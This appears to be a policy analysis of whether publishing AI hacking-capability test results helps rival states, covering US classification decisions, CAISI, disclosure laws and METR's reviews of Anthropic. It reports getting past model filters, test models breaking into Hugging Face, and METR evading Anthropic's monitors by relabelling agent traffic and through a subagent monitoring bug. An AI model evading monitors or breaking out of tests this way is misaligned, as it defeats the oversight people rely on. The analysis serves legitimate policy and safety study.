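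The argument is stronger about where a rival directs its effort than about whether it competes at all. Z.ai's engineers could see from the company's table that they had caught up on reproducing flaws but were far behind on exploiting them. Without the American exploit scores, they would have known only that GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2. It is not known whether they acted on the comparison.

Aiming at a public benchmark can also mislead a developer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to do well on common benchmarks at the expense of broader ability. GLM-5.3 doesn't fit that pattern well. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its largest gains came in exploiting them, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as more than the designers had intended.

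### Can a rival simply repeat the tests?

The opposing argument is that secrecy is futile because anyone with access to a released model can test it. This is largely true of ordinary commercial models. NSFOCUS reported that in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 44 of 56 flags and broke through two simulated three-layer networks. Anthropic's restrictions don't keep Chinese users out entirely. According to Martin, days before the minister's article Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates in Hunan.

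The tests are just as easy to obtain. CyberGym is public, and so is ExploitGym, which Berkeley RDI (2026) and its partners developed with support from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CAISI would gain almost nothing by keeping secret its CyberGym score for a model on general sale, because others could run the same test themselves.

But the argument fails for models that a rival can't use. NSFOCUS ran its own tests of Opus 4.6, but for Mythos Preview it could only copy what Anthropic and AISI had published. The same applies to any model in the weeks or months when only its developer and a few testers have it. Early publication gives a rival the result sooner even if the model later goes on sale, and the date can matter as much as the score for planning.

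The developer's filters are another obstacle. A Chinese laboratory with an ordinary account can't switch them off, so an exploit-building test would measure the filters as much as the model.

A skilled team might get around the filters, as AISI did with GPT-5.5 in six hours. The team would then have to keep doing so through hundreds of long hacking attempts without the company noticing and closing the account. An intelligence service could probably do this, but it would be far slower and riskier than reading a table of published results. Z.ai ran Chinese models on ExploitGym but none of the American ones, which fits this explanation, although cost could also explain it.

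Private tests, such as the ones AISI and Irregular build for themselves, are the last obstacle. China can build cyber ranges too. Leaked documents appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, as Martin also noted. China can use such a platform to test any model it has, but not a restricted American one.

Published comparisons partly fill that gap. Suppose a Chinese tester runs GPT-5.6 Sol on its own range. Irregular has published results for Sol and Astra on the same challenges, so the tester can use the difference between them to estimate how Astra would do on that range. The estimate would be rough, because models differ in what they are good at and Sol's filters would lower its score. But without Irregular's figures for both models, the tester would have no basis for an estimate.

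Withholding results for restricted models would therefore keep real information from a rival state, but only until a comparable open-weight model appears, which AISI estimates takes 4 to 7 months.

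## The American halt on public reports and the classified benchmark

In June 2026 the US government made some of its testing of AI hacking ability secret. President Donald Trump ordered a classified benchmark on 2 June, and a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that his officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. But CAISI still published three more assessments of Chinese models by September, and Trump did not restrict what American companies could report about their own models.

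### Executive Order 14409

Trump ordered the benchmark in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, America's main electronic spying agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which helps protect civilian networks) had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, so its meaning depends on a secret standard.

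The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser and others. The order could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold or decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reads it as giving the director both powers. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through its standards agency NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

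The agencies may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Trump's order does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. It also does not provide for telling the public or allied governments the results. Hickok (2026) objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order also requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role.

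The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The period ends when the first outside companies get the model, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. Under such a framework, Anthropic would have offered Mythos Preview to the government before its Project Glasswing partners received it.

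Trump specified that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The benchmark is the only thing he ordered the agencies to classify. The order does not require secrecy for the framework, stop CAISI from publishing unclassified tests or limit what companies put in their system cards.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which was based on unnamed sources. According to the summary, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

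No official is known to have explained the pause on the record. The Journal linked it to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. The reported reasons do not include concern about informing foreign governments, although that would explain the pause better. CAISI's reports contain scores rather than instructions for an attack, so stopping them does little to prevent misuse but more to keep a rival from learning how strong a model is.

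The pause may also have come from a dispute between agencies. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful AI systems. If the pause was part of that dispute, concern about foreign readers may have played little part in it.

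CAISI kept publishing after the order. NIST lists three assessments of Chinese models dated after it, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing that CAISI issued under its new name. CAISI released the first assessment, on GLM-5.2, on 17 July, two weeks before the deadline for the benchmark, so it did not wait for the agencies to finish carrying out the order. The Associated Press's report in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), was therefore wrong if taken literally.

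| CAISI's work | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Chinese models | Published | Published in July (twice) and September |
| American scores for comparison | Published, with model names | Named for GLM-5.2, averaged for Kimi K3 |
| Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party talking points | Published for Kimi K2 Thinking | Reportedly dropped |
| Tests of American models before release | More than 40 evaluations by May, probably few of them public | Reportedly continuing, with no known public reports |

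CAISI's reports on Chinese models had stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained about this in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish such findings "as appropriate". Anyone trying to hide American strength would have kept the propaganda findings, which reveal nothing about American hacking ability, and removed the exploit scores in the GLM-5.2 report, which reveal a good deal about it.

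The pause therefore seems to have affected mainly CAISI's tests of American models before their release. CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public results, and its known reports since September 2025 had covered Chinese models. Most of these evaluations of American models were probably never public, so foreign readers lost less in June than the headlines suggested.

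It is not publicly known whether officials exempted the Chinese assessments from the pause or quietly ended it. CAISI had other reasons to publish less. The administration removed one director in April after four days in the job, the next resigned in July, and other staff left. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of the pause from those of losing so many people.

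### Why classify a benchmark

Hickok criticizes the order but also gives the main argument for secrecy, which is that adversaries cannot use a classified benchmark to work out which exploits the US government can and can't detect.

Any set of hacking tests reveals some of what its maker knows. The NSA could build tasks from undisclosed flaws and techniques, and those tasks would probably be harder and more realistic than anything CAISI can publish. If a rival saw them, it could fix the flaws in its own systems and learn to recognise the techniques. It could also notice which of its own methods the tests left out and conclude that the Americans did not know about them.

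Secrecy also keeps the tests useful, as it does for AISI's hardest tasks. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the review. Developers would be tempted to do this even in a voluntary system, because a month's delay hurts a developer whose competitors release new models every few weeks.

The government can also test a model on its own networks. The results would be a list of weaknesses in systems that rival states are trying to enter, and even the strongest critics of the order do not ask for such a list.

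The argument is weaker for a model's overall score. The NSA's score could help a rival, because the NSA might have the model weeks before any outside company and might run it without the developer's filters. But developers usually publish their own results at launch. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra after the order took effect, and AISI published its own report in December. As long as this continues, classification hides only the difference between what the NSA found and what others have published. That difference could be large if the NSA uses bigger budgets and better tools, but a rival would still know roughly how strong the model is.

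### What secrecy costs

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June 2026 to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and took the risk of foreign theft seriously, but argued that open findings help American researchers and companies build better models and benchmarks. He added that CAISI warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models through its reports. His office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

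The government could reply that it can keep tests of American models secret and still publish assessments of Chinese ones. CAISI published such an assessment three weeks after Budd's letter, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted it. Budd's point about research is harder to answer. Researchers still have public benchmarks and the companies' own results, but critics have dismissed some of the companies' results as marketing. Because CAISI published nothing about new American models except as comparisons, the main official check on the companies' claims came from AISI, which belongs to another government.

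Critics worry most about accountability. The threshold determines which models the government will ask to see first, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok argued that the administration could use these powers to pick winners and losers. The government's treatment of Anthropic that June gave this concern some basis. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive did not rely on the order's voluntary framework, but a company that has seen such a power used may hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

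Members of Congress can oversee classified work through classified briefings, but Trump did not require the agencies to give Congress anything, so members had to ask. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days its policy on access to models. They wanted an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary" and, in the longer term, a public framework set by law. Khanna's letter the same month asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pushing for answers.

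Hickok compared AI testing with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria, and courts and journalists can later examine the records. The comparison holds better for the procedure than for the results, because crash-test results are of no use to a foreign military. The government could publish who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal, without releasing any scores.

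Developers have a more practical complaint. Hickok warned that a company's own engineers might not learn how their model scored if they lacked security clearances. The order allows the agencies to share assessments, and a developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it can't use a secret threshold to plan its next model. Smaller companies are worse off because officials briefed only selected firms on the framework. Some of the others may not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. If a capable developer stays out for that reason, the government loses its early look at the model, which would undermine the order's purpose.

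Defenders lose a source of warning. Hickok noted that even security staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not know the results. The government's best reply is that defenders need patches more than test scores, and Trump's order tried to provide them. It told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. It also required a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE.

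However, GOLD EAGLE has a weak legal basis. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. Congress had recently extended those protections only for short periods, and an administration official admitted that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Patches also can't replace a general warning, which helps an organisation decide how much to spend on security before anyone finds a specific flaw. American defenders could still get such warnings from AISI and the AI companies, so the halt on CAISI's reports probably did them little harm. The halt hid little from rivals for the same reason.

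Secrecy can also encourage theft. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, warned that malicious actors might target the sensitive model details that the reviews would concentrate in federal systems. The order calls for protections against hackers and insiders, but a foreign service that can no longer read an assessment has more reason to steal one, and a successful theft would give it far more than CAISI ever published.

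### Senator Warner's remark

On 11 June, two days after the Journal reported the halt, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. This was more sensitive than anything CAISI is known to have published. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

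On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. According to the official, the model had found some flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

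Finding a flaw is very different from exploiting it, as Mythos Preview's failures on the Linux kernel had shown. The official's statement also covered only the first few hours, so it does not rule out that Mythos exploited some of the flaws later, or that human testers did so with its help. The public evidence therefore does not establish whether a break-in occurred.

A foreign intelligence service could still learn from the two accounts that American intelligence agencies had access to Mythos and had tried it on real classified systems, which no published score could reveal. In a public memorandum on 5 June, Trump had also told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

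The service would also learn that the Americans had found flaws in their own secret systems and would presumably fix them. If it was already using one of those flaws, or saving one for later, it would have a reason to act before the repairs. A statement meant to show how dangerous Mythos was could have made the systems less safe for a while. Warner did not name any systems or describe any flaws, so the remark was of little use to an attacker who did not already have a way in.

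Taken literally, the remark would mislead an analyst. Warner did not say how many systems the agencies tested, what counted as breaking in, or how much help the model had. The testers may have given Mythos source code or a starting point inside the network. Governments usually keep classified networks separate from the internet, so a model that starts inside one has already passed a major barrier. An analyst who ignored this might conclude that Mythos could enter almost any protected network from outside, including their own government's. They might also decide that American secrets were easy to steal and recommend an attack that would fail.

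A more sceptical analyst could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the remark as politics. That view gained some support that June, when more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". But they were arguing against the export controls and were not describing the classified tests.

An official report could have corrected both errors by describing the test conditions without naming the systems, as AISI does for its simulated networks. Because the tests were secret, the only correction came from an anonymous official, who had to confirm that they had taken place in order to dispute the result. It came 12 days later, and a foreign service could not check whether it was more accurate than the original claim. Secrecy kept the details from a rival, but it also left the most alarming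 version of the story largely unchallenged.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. An official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with invited companies (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that other companies and US allies would have to guess how the reviews worked.

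People briefed on the meetings soon described the main provisions to reporters. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out a 30-day review. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access.

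The exclusion of open models may help explain why CAISI kept publishing. All its assessments after the order covered open-weight Chinese models. Officials may have decided to review closed American models in secret and publish reports on open Chinese ones. They have not announced such a rule, and American scores in the reports on Chinese models would undermine it.

The secrecy caused trouble even for the companies that officials had briefed. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that representatives who had seen the framework were relying largely on memory. It also reported that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. OpenAI's test models caused such an incident in July, when they broke into Hugging Face.

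Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. The group filed its requests on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, its terms, the names of participants and the criteria for access to models, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold. It argues that none of the requested information is secret, because a White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, adding "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

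The lawyers contrasted the government with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. The research groups METR and Redwood Research released an independent analysis on the same day. Evaluators working on this kind of failure could not find out whether the government's review tested for it. The comparison is a good argument for disclosing which kinds of failure the review covers. It is a much weaker argument for publishing tasks or scores, which Protect Democracy had not requested.

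On 9 September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also urged Trump to release the framework, but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework to hide AI manipulation and corruption*. Both sides could therefore have accepted a redacted version in principle.

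The government's first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. It showed little more than that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

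Cairncross's office sent the refusal letter on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of records that came with the letter.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
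| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the 2015 cybersecurity act. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

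The government's use of Exemption 1 for the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or may have classified only parts of it. The government claimed that it could not release any part of the 60 pages separately, and that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It did not say who would cause the damage, so even here foreign governments are at most an implied reason. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

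The case for withholding is strongest for the list of trusted partners. Each partner has early access to a model that rivals can't buy, so a foreign intelligence service could use the list to choose which companies to break into. The index gives a small hint about the partners, because the government explained that it had drawn them from AI companies' confidential customer lists. However, Anthropic had published the names of a dozen Glasswing partners in April, so it evidently considered that risk acceptable.

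Whether to publish the framework's text is harder to decide. A passage on where the government keeps a model during the review, or how it controls access, could help an intruder, and the agencies would have good reason to remove it. A rival would gain much less from the rest, which selected companies had already seen and reporters had partly described. American developers and Congress would gain more from it than a rival would, because they would learn what the government expects of a company and who makes the decisions.

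Protect Democracy had also asked for records on the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government's only record on this was the draft executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. A foreign analyst would learn nothing about American hacking ability from a discussion of legal powers, and the government did not claim a national security exemption for this record.

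## Laws and outside reviews that publish with parts held back

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have chosen a middle course between full publication and the secrecy of the American review framework. Developers must publish an account of their models' risks but may leave parts out, and regulators sometimes see more than the public does. Some companies have also let outside reviewers read confidential documents and publish their conclusions. Both arrangements can keep sensitive facts from a rival state, but readers have to trust someone else's judgment about whether the missing parts matter.

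### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These can include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

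New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in early 2026 replaced most of its text with wording close to California's. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
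| Public gets | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Government gets | Summaries of risk from internal use, usually every three months; safety incidents within 15 days | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
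| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | Closely follows California | Material that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Who can check them | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can investigate | A new state office oversees developers; the attorney general can sue | The EU's AI Office, which holds the full text |
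| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the European Commission gained power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026 |

California requires companies to publish summaries of their test results, but not scores. Anthropic went well beyond this requirement when it published its count of 181 Firefox exploits, as did OpenAI when it reported how long Astra took to break into a browser. A company that wanted to tell rival states less could cut most of the detail from the cyber section of its system card and still comply.

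A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, partly because the commitments were vague, so even an unredacted framework may tell readers little.

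A developer could cite national security to redact an exploit score it did not want a rival state to see. But if companies redact only their most impressive results, a foreign analyst can treat a redaction notice in the cyber section as a sign of a high score. A company could prevent this by removing the same items for every model, strong or weak, but it would have to give up advertising its good results.

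The EU has the strongest check of the three, because the AI Office can compare the public summary with the full report. But a company may redact even the AI Office's copy where national security law requires it. This exception matters for hacking tests because an American developer that learned its score on the classified benchmark would probably have to leave it out of that copy.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could check whether redactions were justified without the state holding the unredacted documents, leaving one fewer copy for a foreign service to steal.

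### Telling different readers different amounts

Two proposals from 2026 set out in more detail who might see which information. The January proposal, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), defines minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of information that a company could give outside testers. It does this for the training data, the way the company deploys the model, the company's own test results and its safety measures.

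At the minimal level, a company may give outside testers only a yes-or-no statement about its own test results, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the substantial level, testers also get the company's methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The comprehensive level adds full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

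The proposal combines these levels with three depths of access to the model:

| Access level | What testers can do with the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values and retrain it on their own data | Substantial | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | Examine and alter its internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

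Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service another organisation to break into. METR tries to limit that risk by sorting its information into six confidentiality levels. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The second proposal covers what the public should see after an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe four options. The evaluators could publish nothing, or only a statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates. They could instead publish a summary of findings and recommendations, possibly with standard ratings, or a detailed report that includes the evidence.

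A rating might suit hacking ability fairly well. OpenAI's "Critical" label already works like one, since defenders can learn from it that a model is dangerous without learning how many challenges it solved. A foreign analyst could not use such labels to calculate a growth rate or tell which of two "Critical" models was better at hacking. But outsiders could not check the label, and a company or government might choose it for commercial or political reasons. An independent evaluator with access to the scores could reduce that problem by publicly confirming that the label was right.

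The proposal favours detailed reports at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed this limit. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. In exceptional cases, they could send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

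Companies have so far kept more power than this. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Some proposals would also let a company block the findings altogether and disclose only that a review had taken place. That might persuade more companies to take part, but readers could wrongly assume that the review had found no problems.

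### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic produced two versions of the risk report linked from its September system card. It removed passages from the public version, *Risk Report* (2026), while METR received the internal one. The first main section makes eight claims to argue that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. One claim is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Another is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the models its own staff use.

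On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

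Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

METR and Anthropic still agreed that the risk was low, so the redactions mainly hid the reason for that conclusion rather than changing it. A lawmaker deciding whether to require better monitoring would need to know that reason. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, it may stay low for the next model, but if it is low because current models are limited, it will probably rise as they improve, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

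Anthropic had a plausible security reason to leave the examples out. A detailed example of failed monitoring could help an intruder, or an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, avoid detection. From METR's published conclusion, such a person would learn that the monitoring has weaknesses but not how to exploit them. The conclusion also corrects the most important error for the public at little risk, though readers have to trust METR without seeing the examples.

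They had some reason to do so. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions before publication. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they saw only the examples Anthropic had chosen to include and could not search the company's systems for worse ones.

METR had done that on a small scale in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the company's monitoring systems. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitors missed all of it. METR also found a bug that left the work of subordinate agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. METR published both findings. Once a company has fixed such a gap, publishing it helps intruders little and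 lets other developers check their own systems for the same mistake.

In November, Anthropic redacted far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is closer to the concern about rival states than the reasons for most security redactions, because a foreign laboratory is also an AI developer.

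One number shows the effect on readers most clearly. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public sentence was accurate as a best estimate, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. "About two" would have been more informative and would hardly have helped a competitor.

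That small difference affected the safety conclusion too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public wording would have been more confident that the models had not crossed it.

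METR uses a short redaction statement to help readers judge such gaps. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version. The review covered the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument. A redaction statement reveals almost nothing a company wants to keep secret, and governments could attach one to their own reports.

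Holding parts back works less well where experts disagree about what the evidence means, because outsiders can't suggest a better interpretation of evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. METR's November assessment supports her point, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

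A hacking score is easier to verify on the public's behalf than a judgement about risk. Two competent testers who run the same model on the same tasks should get similar results, so the public loses little if one trusted tester confirms a score that stays hidden. Redacting exploit scores therefore harms the public less than redacting the evidence for a risk judgement. A rival may value an exact score more than that evidence, because it can use the score to plan.

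### Delaying publication

A publisher can also release everything after a delay. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer and sets a date for publishing the details, so that the maintainer can distribute a fix first. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero gives the maintainer 90 days and, if the fix arrives in time, waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Anthropic's 90-plus-45-day schedule for flaws found with Mythos Preview follows the same pattern.

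A fixed publication deadline suits a software flaw for two reasons. It puts pressure on the maintainer to fix the flaw, because attackers will be able to read the details after that date. It also gives users time to install the fix, so the details are much less dangerous when they appear. Some danger remains because some users never update, and attackers can sometimes work out a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program.

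Neither reason applies to a capability score. If a model exploits 21 of 41 flaws in a browser engine, that score contains nothing to patch, and no maintainer is working to a deadline. The score is just as revealing after 90 days unless a rival has a model that can do the same thing or newer models have made the result obsolete. A publisher can't predict when either will happen, so it can't know in advance which date to choose.

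The choice would have mattered for Mythos Preview if Anthropic had announced nothing in April 2026 and defenders and foreign governments could have learned about the model's hacking ability only from the published results. Anthropic actually announced the model on 7 April, and GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that came close to it at building exploits, could be downloaded from about 28 August.

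| Delay | Results published | Time until anyone could download GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 April | 143 days |
| 90 days | 6 July | 53 days |
| 135 days | 20 August | 8 days |
| 180 days | 4 October | 37 days too late |

The last column shows how much warning defenders would have had before attackers everywhere could use such a model. It also roughly shows how long a rival state would have known about the American model before it could download a similar one. Delaying publication shortens both periods equally. If Anthropic had waited 90 days, foreign governments would have learned about the model 90 days later, and every hospital and bank that relied on the public announcement would have had 90 fewer days to prepare. After 180 days, the results would have been useless as a warning and of little interest to a rival.

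Nobody could have drawn up this table in April, because the release date of GLM-5.3 was not yet known. AISI later estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. A 135-day delay would have ended 13 days after a comparable open-weight model appeared if the lag was four months, and 79 days before if it was seven. A rule tied to an event would work better than a fixed delay. For example, a publisher could release its figures when an open-weight model came within a set distance of them on a public benchmark or after 90 days, whichever came first.

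A delay by one company would also achieve little. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, a comparable model, in April, so foreign governments would soon have known what American models could do even if Anthropic had published nothing. To work, a delay would have to cover every developer and tester with comparable results, and American officials could not impose one on AISI.

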